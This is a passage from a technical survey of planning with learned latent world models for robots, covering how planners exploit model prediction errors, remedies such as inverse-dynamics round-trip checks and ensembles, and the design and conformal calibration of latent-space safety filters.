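Researchers noticed that planners exploit model errors before they planned in the feature spaces of image encoders. Tian and colleagues count Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) among the works that describe optimising against a learned dynamics model as an adversarial attack on it. They also report that Boney and colleagues (2019), using a model of the state rather than of images, found a case in which the true return fell over the rounds of planning while the predicted return stayed high. Boney and colleagues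 responded by using a denoising autoencoder to penalise unusual plans. This network learns to remove noise from recorded trajectories, so it can indicate when a planned trajectory is unusual.

### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues tested this on published world models trained by other groups. One was DINO-WM, which predicts in the feature space of the frozen image encoder DINOv2. Another was LeWorldModel, which they ran on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and on TwoRoom, another navigation task with a door. They executed the plan after every round, always from the same starting state, and compared the model's predicted cost with the cost in the simulator.

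Over 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks, but the true cost reached its minimum early and then rose. On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60. The declines were smaller on Cube (from 0.68 to 0.64) and TwoRoom (from 0.80 to 0.77).

These rates understate how many working plans the search discarded. On Wall, the search had a working plan in at least one round for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan worked for only 58. It therefore lost a working plan on 64 of the 122 problems, or 52%, a share Tian and colleagues call the *adversarial rate*. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where they could compare the lost plan with the failing final plan, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

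They measured the adversarial rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages candidate plans and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost. In seven combinations, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved. The table also gives the success of the final plan with and without the round-trip check, a repair that Tian and colleagues propose.

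| World model, task, planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the final plan | Adversarial rate | Final success alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher, cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
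| LeWorldModel, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, Cube, cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost none. Those two both used DINO-WM with the cross-entropy method, one on PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) and one on PointMaze (steering a ball through a maze). Agrawal and colleagues had also found practically no gap between predicted and true cost for the cross-entropy method with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Their result is therefore compatible with the collapse on Wall, and a planner's good record on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

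The test needs no training and about 50 problems, but it needs a simulator or a setup that can return to the same starting state 30 times. Executing the failing plans on a real robot among people would be dangerous. The rate counts a problem as solved if any of the 30 plans worked, even by luck, so a few lost problems are not alarming.

### Why the model's own predictions do not reveal the failure

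Recognising a bad plan before executing it would take less work. Tian and colleagues tried this on the problems that the cross-entropy method had solved in at least one round. They evaluated each suspicion score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. The AUROC is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for guessing.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
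|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other scores for unfamiliar inputs | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These numbers result from the search, which has already adjusted every surviving plan until its predicted ending looks like the goal, and the goal looks like the training data. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, because many failing plans there used actions larger than any in the training data. On Cube, these scores reached at most 0.56.

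To compare two world models, a designer should therefore look at how well each ranks the candidates that the search would keep. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) does this by executing candidates and comparing the 10% with the lowest predicted cost to the 10% with the lowest realised cost. It also measures selection regret, or how much worse the chosen candidate turns out than the best one available. A rank correlation over all candidates can be high because the model separates very bad plans from decent ones, which the search can do easily anyway.

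### The round-trip check

The planner only has to rank a bad plan below a good one for the same problem, not recognise it in isolation, so a modest penalty can be enough. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues computes its penalty with an inverse-dynamics network. Toso and colleagues use such a network to train the encoder, but with the round-trip check the world model stays unchanged and the planner uses the network during the search.

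The network $g$ learns from real consecutive images in the training data. For each candidate plan, the check applies $g$ to the *predicted* latent states and compares the result with the planned actions. If the model predicts a movement that the planned action would not produce in the real data, the two disagree. The planner then minimises

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a), \qquad r(a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left\| g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\right\|^2.$$

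Here $\hat c$ is the ordinary predicted cost, $r$ is the disagreement, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round, which puts cost and disagreement on the same scale. The designer chooses only $\beta$.

Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.9, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a disagreement of 0.1. The planner chooses the working plan when the weight on the disagreement exceeds $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$.

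The function $s$ adds up the actions in a block. These world models predict one latent state for every five actions, and many blocks of five lead to the same place. If movements add up, a push of 1 and four pauses end in the same place in any order. A network that has to predict all five actions can do no better than the average, 0.2 each, which gives a squared error of 0.8 for a plan that works perfectly. The sum is 1 in every order, so a network can recover it. On TwoRoom, a network predicted the sums almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.96$) and the individual actions no better than always guessing their mean would ($R^2 = -0.04$).

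The network takes 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time. On Wall, it lowered the adversarial rate of the cross-entropy method from 52% to 10%. In round 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost still carried over to the true costs with the check, compared with 44% without it.

The gains are smaller when the agent replans. The check raised success from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall. The gain on Wall is small because the standard protocol there stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent recover with a second plan. Replanning can correct a recoverable mistake, such as stopping on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo the harm when a robot hits a person.

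The check can hurt planners that already work well. It brought no significant gain for any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and with the cross-entropy method on PushT, JEPA-WM's success rate fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not applying the check to sound planners. The check suits tasks in which actions add up, which probably explains why it brought little gain on Reacher, a two-jointed arm driven by torques.

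A long enough search can also make the check less effective. Success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30. The inverse-dynamics network has errors of its own, and a planner that minimises the network's disagreement can exploit them.

### Faulty position labels

The worst adversarial rates, 68% and 52%, both come from DINO-WM on Wall, and Tian and colleagues traced them to a mistake in the published training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored position readings. The model learned both rates and predicted half the true change in the agent's position, though its validation loss was normal. If a planner relies on the stored rate to cover ten units, it chooses actions that add up to ten, and the agent travels twenty.

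Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. Reading the positions from the images instead gave a success rate of 0.85 and an adversarial rate of 3%. The same retraining on the original labels reached only 0.42 success on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

The round-trip check reached 0.76 without anyone knowing about the mistake, and the remaining gap to the corrected model was not statistically significant. This supports the check, but it also means that the worst collapse came largely from a fixable data error. The evidence for a general problem comes more from Cube and Reacher, where the rates were between 16% and 47%.

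The validation loss looked normal because the validation data contained the same mistake. Anyone who trains a world model on several kinds of measurement can look for this kind of error directly by checking whether the same action moves the agent equally far in each.

### Clipping, stopping early and ensembles

The simplest remedy is to clip every sampled action to the range of the training data. Clipping takes almost no computation, and it lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping, and the rate stayed at 16%. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, and limits on single actions cannot rule out such sequences. Clipping also lowered success on Cube and TwoRoom.

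Stopping the search early also adds no computation, but it requires knowing when to stop. Even when Tian and colleagues chose the best stopping round after seeing the test results, success on Wall was 0.56, compared with 0.76 with the check.

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. The planner penalises actions on which the models disagree, because disagreement usually means that the training data did not determine the answer. With four retrained predictors alongside the original, success on Wall was 0.61. This method requires four more training runs and several times as many predictions per candidate. Disagreement also does not reveal errors that all the models share, such as those learned from the same faulty labels.

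| Remedy (one search, no replanning) | Wall | Cube | Cost | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 | | |
| Clip actions to the training range | 0.52 | 0.61 | None | Bad combinations of ordinary actions |
| Stop at the best round | 0.56 | 0.68 | Executing test plans to find the round | Errors the search finds early |
| Penalise ensemble disagreement | 0.61 | not tested | Four more predictors | Errors the members share |
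| Compare single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | One small network | Penalises some working plans |
| Round-trip check on block sums | 0.76 | 0.79 | One small network | Errors that also fool that network |
| Retrain on corrected labels | 0.82 | not tested | Finding the mistake | Any other gap in the data |

### Checking each action

The table's comparison of single actions comes from *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), which introduced the use of an inverse-dynamics network as a check during planning. *ACID* adds this check because the usual cost scores only the predicted final state and ignores whether the real environment could produce the steps leading to it.

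The tests covered four world models and six tasks. With LeWorldModel, the success rate rose from 70% to 74% on Cube, from 76% to 88% on Reacher and from 96% to 100% on PushT. Another latent model gained between 4 and 14 points on the same tasks. With DINO-WM, the final shape of a rope was much closer to its target, although that comparison used only ten test cases. On outdoor navigation, the error fell by about 2%. On Reacher, planning with 30 samples and the check did at least as well as planning with 300 samples without it. The network takes 9% to 39% as long to run as the world model, but using fewer samples saves more time than that.

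With replanning on Cube, Tian and colleagues found that their own version of the per-action check raised success from 0.70 to 0.75, close to what *ACID* reports, and that the block sums raised it to 0.81. On Wall, also with replanning, the per-action check lowered success from 0.88 to 0.76.

*ACID* describes a weakness that also applies to block sums. The check assumes that two consecutive observations identify the action between them. This assumption is less reliable when the sensors miss part of the situation or when something other than the agent changes the outcome. If a person blocks the delivery robot and the model predicts that it will stop, an inverse-dynamics network may infer that the robot was commanded to stop, and the check then penalises a correct prediction.

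Other work makes the same comparison during training. *FICReg* trains an inverse-dynamics network on real transitions, freezes it, and uses it to evaluate the predictor's output. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains the predictor to compare what an action did with what other actions would have done, and reports better planning with LeWorldModel.

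### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

If the planner reaches regions that the training data do not cover, an obvious answer is to collect data there. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a different kind of planner, which improves a single action sequence by following the gradient of the predicted cost. They ran the planner, executed its actions in a simulator, encoded the states the simulator produced, added them to the training data and retrained the predictor.

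The method improved success on one of three tasks, from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, which is still below the 92% reached by the cross-entropy method. Success stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. The gap between predicted and true cost did not shrink. The method also requires either a simulator, which most real tasks lack, or running plans that may fail in the real world.

Agrawal and colleagues' second method worked better and needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the latent state and action that most increases the prediction error, then trains the predictor to still output the original next state. Gradient-based planning with the retrained model succeeded in 92% of trials on PushT, 98% on PointMaze and 96% on Wall. They attribute the gain to a smoother cost surface with fewer false minima. For the simulated tasks, they report cross-entropy method results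 only with the original model, though they also tried that method with the retrained model on a separate task, planning human body movements.

This training may carry a safety risk because it teaches the predictor to treat slightly different latent states alike. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the block's position barely changed the world model's latent state, so a predictor trained this way might learn to ignore that small difference. Agrawal and colleagues found that large changes to the latent state hurt planning, but they did not test hazards.

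### Hallucination and data coverage

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic about both detecting errors and removing them with data. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated control tasks and studied *hallucinations*, predictions that look plausible but depart from what really happens. They distinguish three kinds:

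- The encoder and decoder already misrepresent the current scene, for example by drawing the walls of a maze from the training data in place of the real ones.
- The predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- Over several steps, the prediction drifts into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point.

Three proposed warning signals need no labels. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original latent state. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the last steps of computing it, and the third measures how much the prediction varies between random seeds. The signals reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.94 on held-out recordings.

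These figures are compatible with the near-chance scores that Tian and colleagues found, because Hansen and Wang tested their signals on recorded action sequences, whereas Tian and colleagues tested other scores on plans that a search had already optimised to look good. A signal that works on recorded sequences may fail on optimised plans, and nobody has yet reported testing these three signals on a planner's final plans. Simply measuring the amount of motion in the scene detected drift about as well as the signals did, with an AUROC of 0.93.

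Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "first and foremost, a data-coverage problem". Sampling the training data evenly across tasks, instead of across video frames, reduced all three kinds of hallucination without extra resources. For ten new tasks, they used the first warning signal to choose where to explore and collected 50 trajectories per task. The planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, compared with 0.362 for data from experts or human players.

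Their results also show that better prediction does not always lead to better planning. Retraining on 50 trajectories of random actions turned very poor image reconstructions into good ones but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score averages only three runs per task, so the drop is uncertain. Still, this drop, the mixed results of Agrawal and colleagues, and the faulty labels on Wall together suggest that more data helps when the data are correct and cover the actions the planner will consider.

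Some methods correct the model's predictions. *MEND* (2026) scores each region of a predicted latent state and either moves suspicious regions back towards valid states during planning or records them for later retraining. This correction makes predictions look realistic, but on Wall the predictions for failing plans already looked realistic.

### A merged hazard can leave no error to find

All these remedies address a mismatch between what the model predicts and what happens when the robot acts. The delivery robot that cannot tell an empty doorway from an occupied one produces no such mismatch, because it reaches the office as predicted even when it hits someone on the way. A plan that reaches the goal is not adversarial under Tian and colleagues' definition, so the robot's adversarial rate is zero.

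None of the remedies would change the robot's route. Driving through a door is an ordinary action, so clipping leaves it alone. The members of an ensemble all make the same correct prediction. The inverse-dynamics network recovers exactly the action that the planner chose. Retraining on the robot's own trips adds data that the model already predicts perfectly. A better search would only make the robot choose the door more consistently. (A proof that a merged hazard can leave no trace in the model's error belongs with the question of how to carry a proof over to the real system.)

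Whether such a planner behaves dangerously depends on whether the dangerous route scores higher than the safe one. The robot goes through the door because that route earns a reward of 1 and the detour earns 0.8. If the detour earned 1.01, the same planner would never hit anyone, even though it still couldn't tell the safe route from the dangerous one. Its clean record would therefore not be evidence that it is safe in the next building. The planning horizon can also determine the choice. Suppose the door route takes four steps and the detour takes seven. A planner that looks five steps ahead and scores the distance to the goal will choose the door, because only that route reaches the goal within five steps.

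Keeping the person in the latent state is necessary but not enough. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that the cross-entropy method ranks candidates only by their latent distance to the goal. A planner can therefore have full information about the person and still drive through the door, because its objective has no term for harm. Adding a harm term or a safety filter fixes this case, but neither helps when the encoder has merged the scenes with and without the person.

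A tester can separate these failures by recording, for each executed plan, the distance between the predicted and real latent states and whether the outcome was safe. If a plan causes harm and the distance is large, this points to an exploited model error, and the remedies above apply. If the distance is small, the harm points to either a latent space that merges hazardous states with safe ones or a cost that ignores harm, and a probe on the latent state can distinguish the two.

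A planner that takes safety into account can also exploit errors in the safety check. Suppose a filter misses 2% of hazardous actions, independently of one another, and a search proposes 100 hazardous plans that all have a lower predicted cost than any safe one. The chance that the filter accepts at least one of them is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%, in which case the planner will choose a hazardous plan. A miss rate measured on random actions is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will perform on the plans a search proposes, so the designer has to measure it on those plans too.

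## Building and calibrating a safety filter on the latent state

The safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues relies on the safety value, their estimate of whether the robot can still avoid failure. They build this value from the failure classifier and compute it inside the world model, so the robot does not have to cause more accidents to learn to prevent them.

### From a failure classifier to a safety value

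The classifier is a small network $\ell(z)$ that learns from labelled observations to output a positive number, the *margin*, for safe latent states and a negative number for failures. Its training loss is

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max(0,\, m - \ell(z)) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max(0,\, m + \ell(z)),$$

which reaches zero once every safe state scores at least $m$ and every failure at most $-m$. Each group has its own average, so a few failures count as much as many safe states. The constant $m$ is positive because otherwise a network that outputs zero everywhere would have no loss. All latent states with a negative margin make up the *failure set*.

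The safety value $V$ extends the margin into the future:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. A state's value is therefore the worse of its present margin and the best future that any action can still reach. A negative value means that the robot has failed or that, according to the model, it will fail whatever it does.

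Suppose a block can be upright, tipping or fallen, and a classifier assigns these states margins of 1, 0.5 and −1. A tipping block falls whatever the robot arm does, and a fallen block stays down. The fallen state has a value of −1. The tipping state's value is the smaller of its own margin, 0.5, and the fallen state's value, −1, so it is also −1, although the classifier rates that state as safe.

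This recursion does not settle the value of the upright state. If the arm holds still, the block stays upright, so the equation reads $V = \min\{1, \max(V, -1)\}$, and every number from −1 to 1 satisfies it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use a discounted version that Fisac and colleagues proposed in 2019,

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

which has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the upright block has a value of 1, the tipping block −0.985 and the fallen block −1.

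Discounting also weakens warnings about distant failures. If the margin stays at 0.5 until the block falls, a state from which the fall is inevitable in $k$ steps has the value $0.5 - 1.5\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.85$, the value is positive when the fall is seven or more steps away, so the filter would classify the state as safe. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value is still negative when the fall is 10,000 steps away. Seo and colleagues, who build on this method, start training with a discount of 0.85 and raise it to 0.9999.

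Solving the recursion exactly is infeasible for a latent state of 544 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ with reinforcement learning and train a backup policy to pick the action with the highest value. They do all the training in the model's predictions. In the simulated car task, each practice run starts from a recorded observation and lasts at most 25 steps, because longer runs might drift away from the training data.

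### Switching to the backup action

The robot takes the backup action whenever the safety value of the predicted next state is at or below the filter's threshold. A threshold of zero would be correct if the value were exact, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 for the simulated block task and 0.3 on a real arm, which leaves room for numerical errors and delays.

The simulated car's true state has only three variables, so the latent filter could be checked against an exact solution. The filter wrongly rated 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. A filter trained the same way on the true state made these errors on 1.1% and 0.8% of states, respectively. From 250 starting states where an exact controller avoids the obstacle, the latent backup policy avoided it 240 times and the true-state backup policy 246 times. So little safety information was lost in this task, though the obstacle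 was in plain view and never moved.

The filter also depends on which actions the recordings contain. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on driving straight and turning left, the filter was too restrictive, rating states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 careful grasps and 150 spills, and people labelled the visible failures by hand. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on two policies trained on human demonstrations. The demonstrators for the weaker policy had sealed the bag and lifted it by its closed end, so that policy had never encountered a spill. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle.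 The stronger policy, which had learned to grasp the bag by the middle, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

With fifteen runs per condition, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the results suggest that a filter can help a poor policy without hindering a good one. The filter did not learn from either policy, so it also worked when a person controlled the arm.

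### Correcting the action gradually

A switching filter does nothing until the last moment and then steers away from danger as strongly as it can. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a function $h$ that is non-negative on safe states, and the filter requires every action to satisfy

$$h(z_{t+1}) \geq (1-\eta)\,h(z_t),$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The filter then picks the permitted action closest to the one that the planner proposed.

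Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a person, the robot starts a metre away, and the planner wants to advance half a metre per step. A switching filter that allows any positive distance lets the robot take the first step at full speed and intervenes at the second. A barrier filter with $\eta = 0.2$ lets the robot cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance per step, so it slows down as it approaches, with first steps of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.13 metres.

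Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) learned control barrier functions on the latent state of a world model in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. This needs extra care because the failure classifier's loss is zero as soon as safe states are above $m$ and failed states are below $-m$, so the margin can jump from clearly safe to clearly unsafe within one step. A barrier filter built on such a function gets no earlier warning than a switching filter. For the filter to make gradual corrections, the function has to fall steadily as danger approaches.

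### Setting the threshold from held-out hazards

A threshold such as 0.3 does not tell anyone how many hazards will pass. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from recorded hazards so that the designer can bound that number. Mootz and colleagues used it in their maze, where a classifier gives each action a danger score and the filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold. The same procedure works for a safety value if its sign is reversed. It has four steps:

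1. Fix the encoder and the classifier.
2. Collect hazards that played no part in training either of them. Mootz and colleagues had 598 episodes with at least one hazard and took one hazard from each, since hazards from the same episode are not independent.
3. Score the hazards and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For $n$ hazards and an allowed miss rate $\delta$, calculate $k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$ and use the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold.

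With 598 hazards and a rate of 2%, $0.02 \times 599$ is 11.98, so $k$ is 11 and the threshold is the 11th smallest score. A new hazard from the same source as the other 598 is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. It gets past the filter only if it takes one of the lowest 11, so the probability is 11/599, or about 1.8%.

The number of hazards limits how strong a claim the designer can make. A 2% rate needs at least 49 hazards, because with fewer, $k$ is zero and there is no score to use as the threshold. With 49, the threshold is the lowest score, and a new hazard passes with a probability of 1/50. In general, $n$ has to be at least $1/\delta - 1$, so a rate of 0.2% needs 499 hazards and a rate of 0.01% needs 9,999.

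The bound holds for any classifier, even one that assigns scores at random, but a filter built on random scores would refuse about 98% of safe actions too.

Rejecting hazardous actions keeps the robot safe only if the backup policy works. Mootz and colleagues prove that the robot leaves the set of recoverable states in one step with probability at most $\delta$, provided that the backup policy always leads from a recoverable state to a place where the robot can remain safe. Their backup policy brakes for ten actions. They checked 2,500 rollouts of it, and in every one the ball had stopped and touched nothing afterwards. A delivery robot on a slope or a car on a motorway would need a better backup than braking.

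### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the average acceptance rate over all hazards, which is why a filter with a 2% bound could accept 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block in the maze.

The guaranteed miss rate is also an average over the sets of hazards that the designer might have collected for calibration, so a particular filter can miss more. With 49 hazards, the threshold is the lowest score among them. If none of the 49 comes from the 5% of hazards that the classifier rates least dangerous, the filter will miss more than 5% of new hazards. The chance of that is $0.95^{49}$, or about 8%. With 598 hazards, a miss rate above 5% is extremely unlikely, but the filter still has about a 35% chance of missing more than 2%. A designer who wants 95% confidence that a particular filter misses at most 2% can set the threshold at the 7th smallest score instead of the 11th.

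How often the filter refuses safe actions also depends on which hazards are used to calibrate it. Mootz and colleagues repeated the calibration 200 times with different hazards from the same episodes. In the middle 80% of repetitions, the filter on the frozen world model refused between 26% and 34% of safe actions.

The assumption that new hazards resemble the calibration ones is harder to satisfy. Suppose a designer calibrates on random actions, and 90% of the hazards involve a wall while 10% involve a block. The filter catches all the wall hazards but misses a fifth of the block hazards, so its overall miss rate is 2%. If a planner's goals lie behind the block, so that half of the hazards it proposes involve the block, the miss rate rises to 10%, even though the filter is the same and each kind of hazard is as easy to detect as before.

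This happens even when the planner doesn't account for the filter, so it adds to the harm done by a planner that exploits the filter's errors. The filter's interventions also take the robot to states that the recordings may not contain.

A designer can reduce the problem by running the planner with the filter in a simulator and calibrating on the hazards the planner proposes. The resulting bound applies to that planner, set of tasks and filter. Changing the threshold changes which states the robot visits next, so the designer should measure the miss rate again after recalibrating.

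### Hazards that the training data do not contain

Calibration cannot cover hazards that are missing from the recordings. Nakamura and colleagues trained their filter on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth over the table, but it failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. They suspect that the image encoder gave the M&M's and Skittles bags similar latent states, and that the latent dynamics model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

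Seo and colleagues give a clearer example in simulation. A car has to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but no recorded drive enters the rectangle. When they rolled the model forward along a path into the rectangle, the predicted images showed the car jumping out to a safe place. The safety value is trained on such predictions, so it rates the path as safe.

Their remedy is to treat unreliable predictions as failures. They train an ensemble of five to ten small networks, each of which predicts the next latent state as a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance. The networks can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy or because the training data did not cover the situation. The filter should avoid the situations that the data did not cover, but avoiding every noisy outcome would make it too cautious. Seo and colleagues separate the two with the *Jensen-Rényi divergence*,

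$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k), \qquad H(p) = -\log \int p(x)^2\,dx,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the distribution that network $k$ predicts and $H$ is a form of entropy. The divergence subtracts the uncertainty within each network's prediction from the uncertainty of all the predictions combined.

For example, if two networks predict a single number with means 2 apart and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two networks. If each standard deviation is 3, the divergence is only 0.05, because a gap of 2 is small relative to the predicted noise. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them.

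The new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

with a positive constant $\kappa$ and a threshold $\epsilon$. It is negative if the classifier detects a failure or the divergence exceeds $\epsilon$. Because the recursion for the safety value uses this margin, the filter intervenes before the robot reaches an unfamiliar situation, and the backup policy learns to stay where the model is reliable.

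Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on familiar recordings because they have no recordings of unknown failures. In one task, they took the 95th percentile of $u$ in each of 100 calibration trajectories and set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these values. The 95th percentile of $u$ in a new familiar trajectory then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms but not how many unknown hazards the filter misses.

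The filter was tested on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Filter active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Safety value without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With the variance of the ensemble's means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
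| With the Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Filtering with the divergence cut failures from 30% to 20% of runs. Filtering with the variance prevented slightly more failures but left 28% of runs unfinished. The divergence filter was better, but it was still active more than a third of the time. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation.

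On a real arm playing Jenga, the filter let fewer towers collapse than the filter without uncertainty in replays of 50 recorded failures. If even the backup action has a divergence above the threshold, an extended version of the filter stops the robot so that a person can take over. This suits an arm beside a tower of blocks, where stopping is safe.

### Unfamiliar scenes with familiar latent states

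An uncertainty score can detect an unfamiliar situation only if the situation looks unfamiliar in the data the score uses. Seo and colleagues compared their divergence with a score that measures how common a latent state is in the training data, using a car task in which no training drive entered the failure region. The safety value trained with this score recognised 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for the divergence. When the model wrongly predicts that the car is in a safe place, the predicted latent state looks ordinary, so a score that checks only that state misses the error. Scoring the latent state together with the action raised the share to 87%, because it can flag an unusual combination before the model makes the wrong prediction.

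Giving the ensemble the action as well as the latent state does not help if the encoder maps an unfamiliar scene to a familiar latent state. Suppose no recording of the delivery robot contains a child sitting behind the glass door, and the encoder, which has learned to represent standing adults, gives that scene the same latent state as an empty doorway. For any given action, the ensemble then receives the same input in both scenes, and its divergence is low in both because its networks were trained on many empty doorways. A larger ensemble or a better-calibrated threshold would not distinguish the two scenes.

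Researchers call this problem *feature collapse*. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) studied uncertainty estimates computed from a neural network's features. They found that unconstrained training can map inputs far from the training data to the same features as the training data, and they proposed constraining the network to approximately preserve distances between inputs.

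Preserving distances conflicts with the purpose of a compact latent state. An encoder that separates a child from an empty doorway because the images differ will also separate two patterns of carpet, and the uncertainty score may then stop the robot at every new carpet. Another option is to check the camera image directly. For example, a decoder could reconstruct the scene from the latent state, and a child missing from the reconstruction would show up as a difference from the image. That check would still have to distinguish a child from a new poster on the wall.

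### Correcting the safety value from observed errors

The members of an ensemble can also share an error in a situation that looks familiar. Cao and Bansal found this in their slippery zone, where the car moves faster than in training. The networks made the same wrong prediction, so the divergence stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle. Another method, by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), adjusts the filter's threshold when the learned safety value differs from the value computed one step later. That signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both values came from the same faulty model.

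Cao and Bansal therefore compare each prediction with what happens next. At every step, the filter measures the *latent prediction error*

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|,$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted latent state and $z_t$ is the latent state that the encoder computes from the new observation. It then considers all latent states within a radius $q$ of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. When recent errors are small, the radius shrinks and the filter behaves almost like the original. When errors grow, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

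*Adaptive conformal inference* sets the radius. The designer chooses how often the error may exceed it, for example 20% of the time. The filter takes a quantile of the past errors as the radius and adjusts the quantile after every step,

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a single excess lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to 0.16, so the filter uses the 84% quantile instead of the 80% quantile. A step without an excess raises it from 0.2 to 0.21.

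Under this rule, the long-run share of excesses approaches $\alpha$ for any sequence of errors, even if they change over time or depend on the robot's own actions. The guarantee is weak over short periods. With these settings, the share after $T$ steps is within $17/T$ of 20%, so after 100 steps it could be anywhere between 3% and 37%. The guarantee also covers only prediction errors and does not bound accidents. The same rule would be a poor way to set a threshold directly from missed hazards, because the threshold would tighten only after the filter had let the robot cause harm.

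A second conformal calibration, on recorded trajectories, caps the radius to keep the filter from searching latent states that no real scene could produce. Before the filter has observed any errors, it uses the full capped radius, so it is most cautious then.

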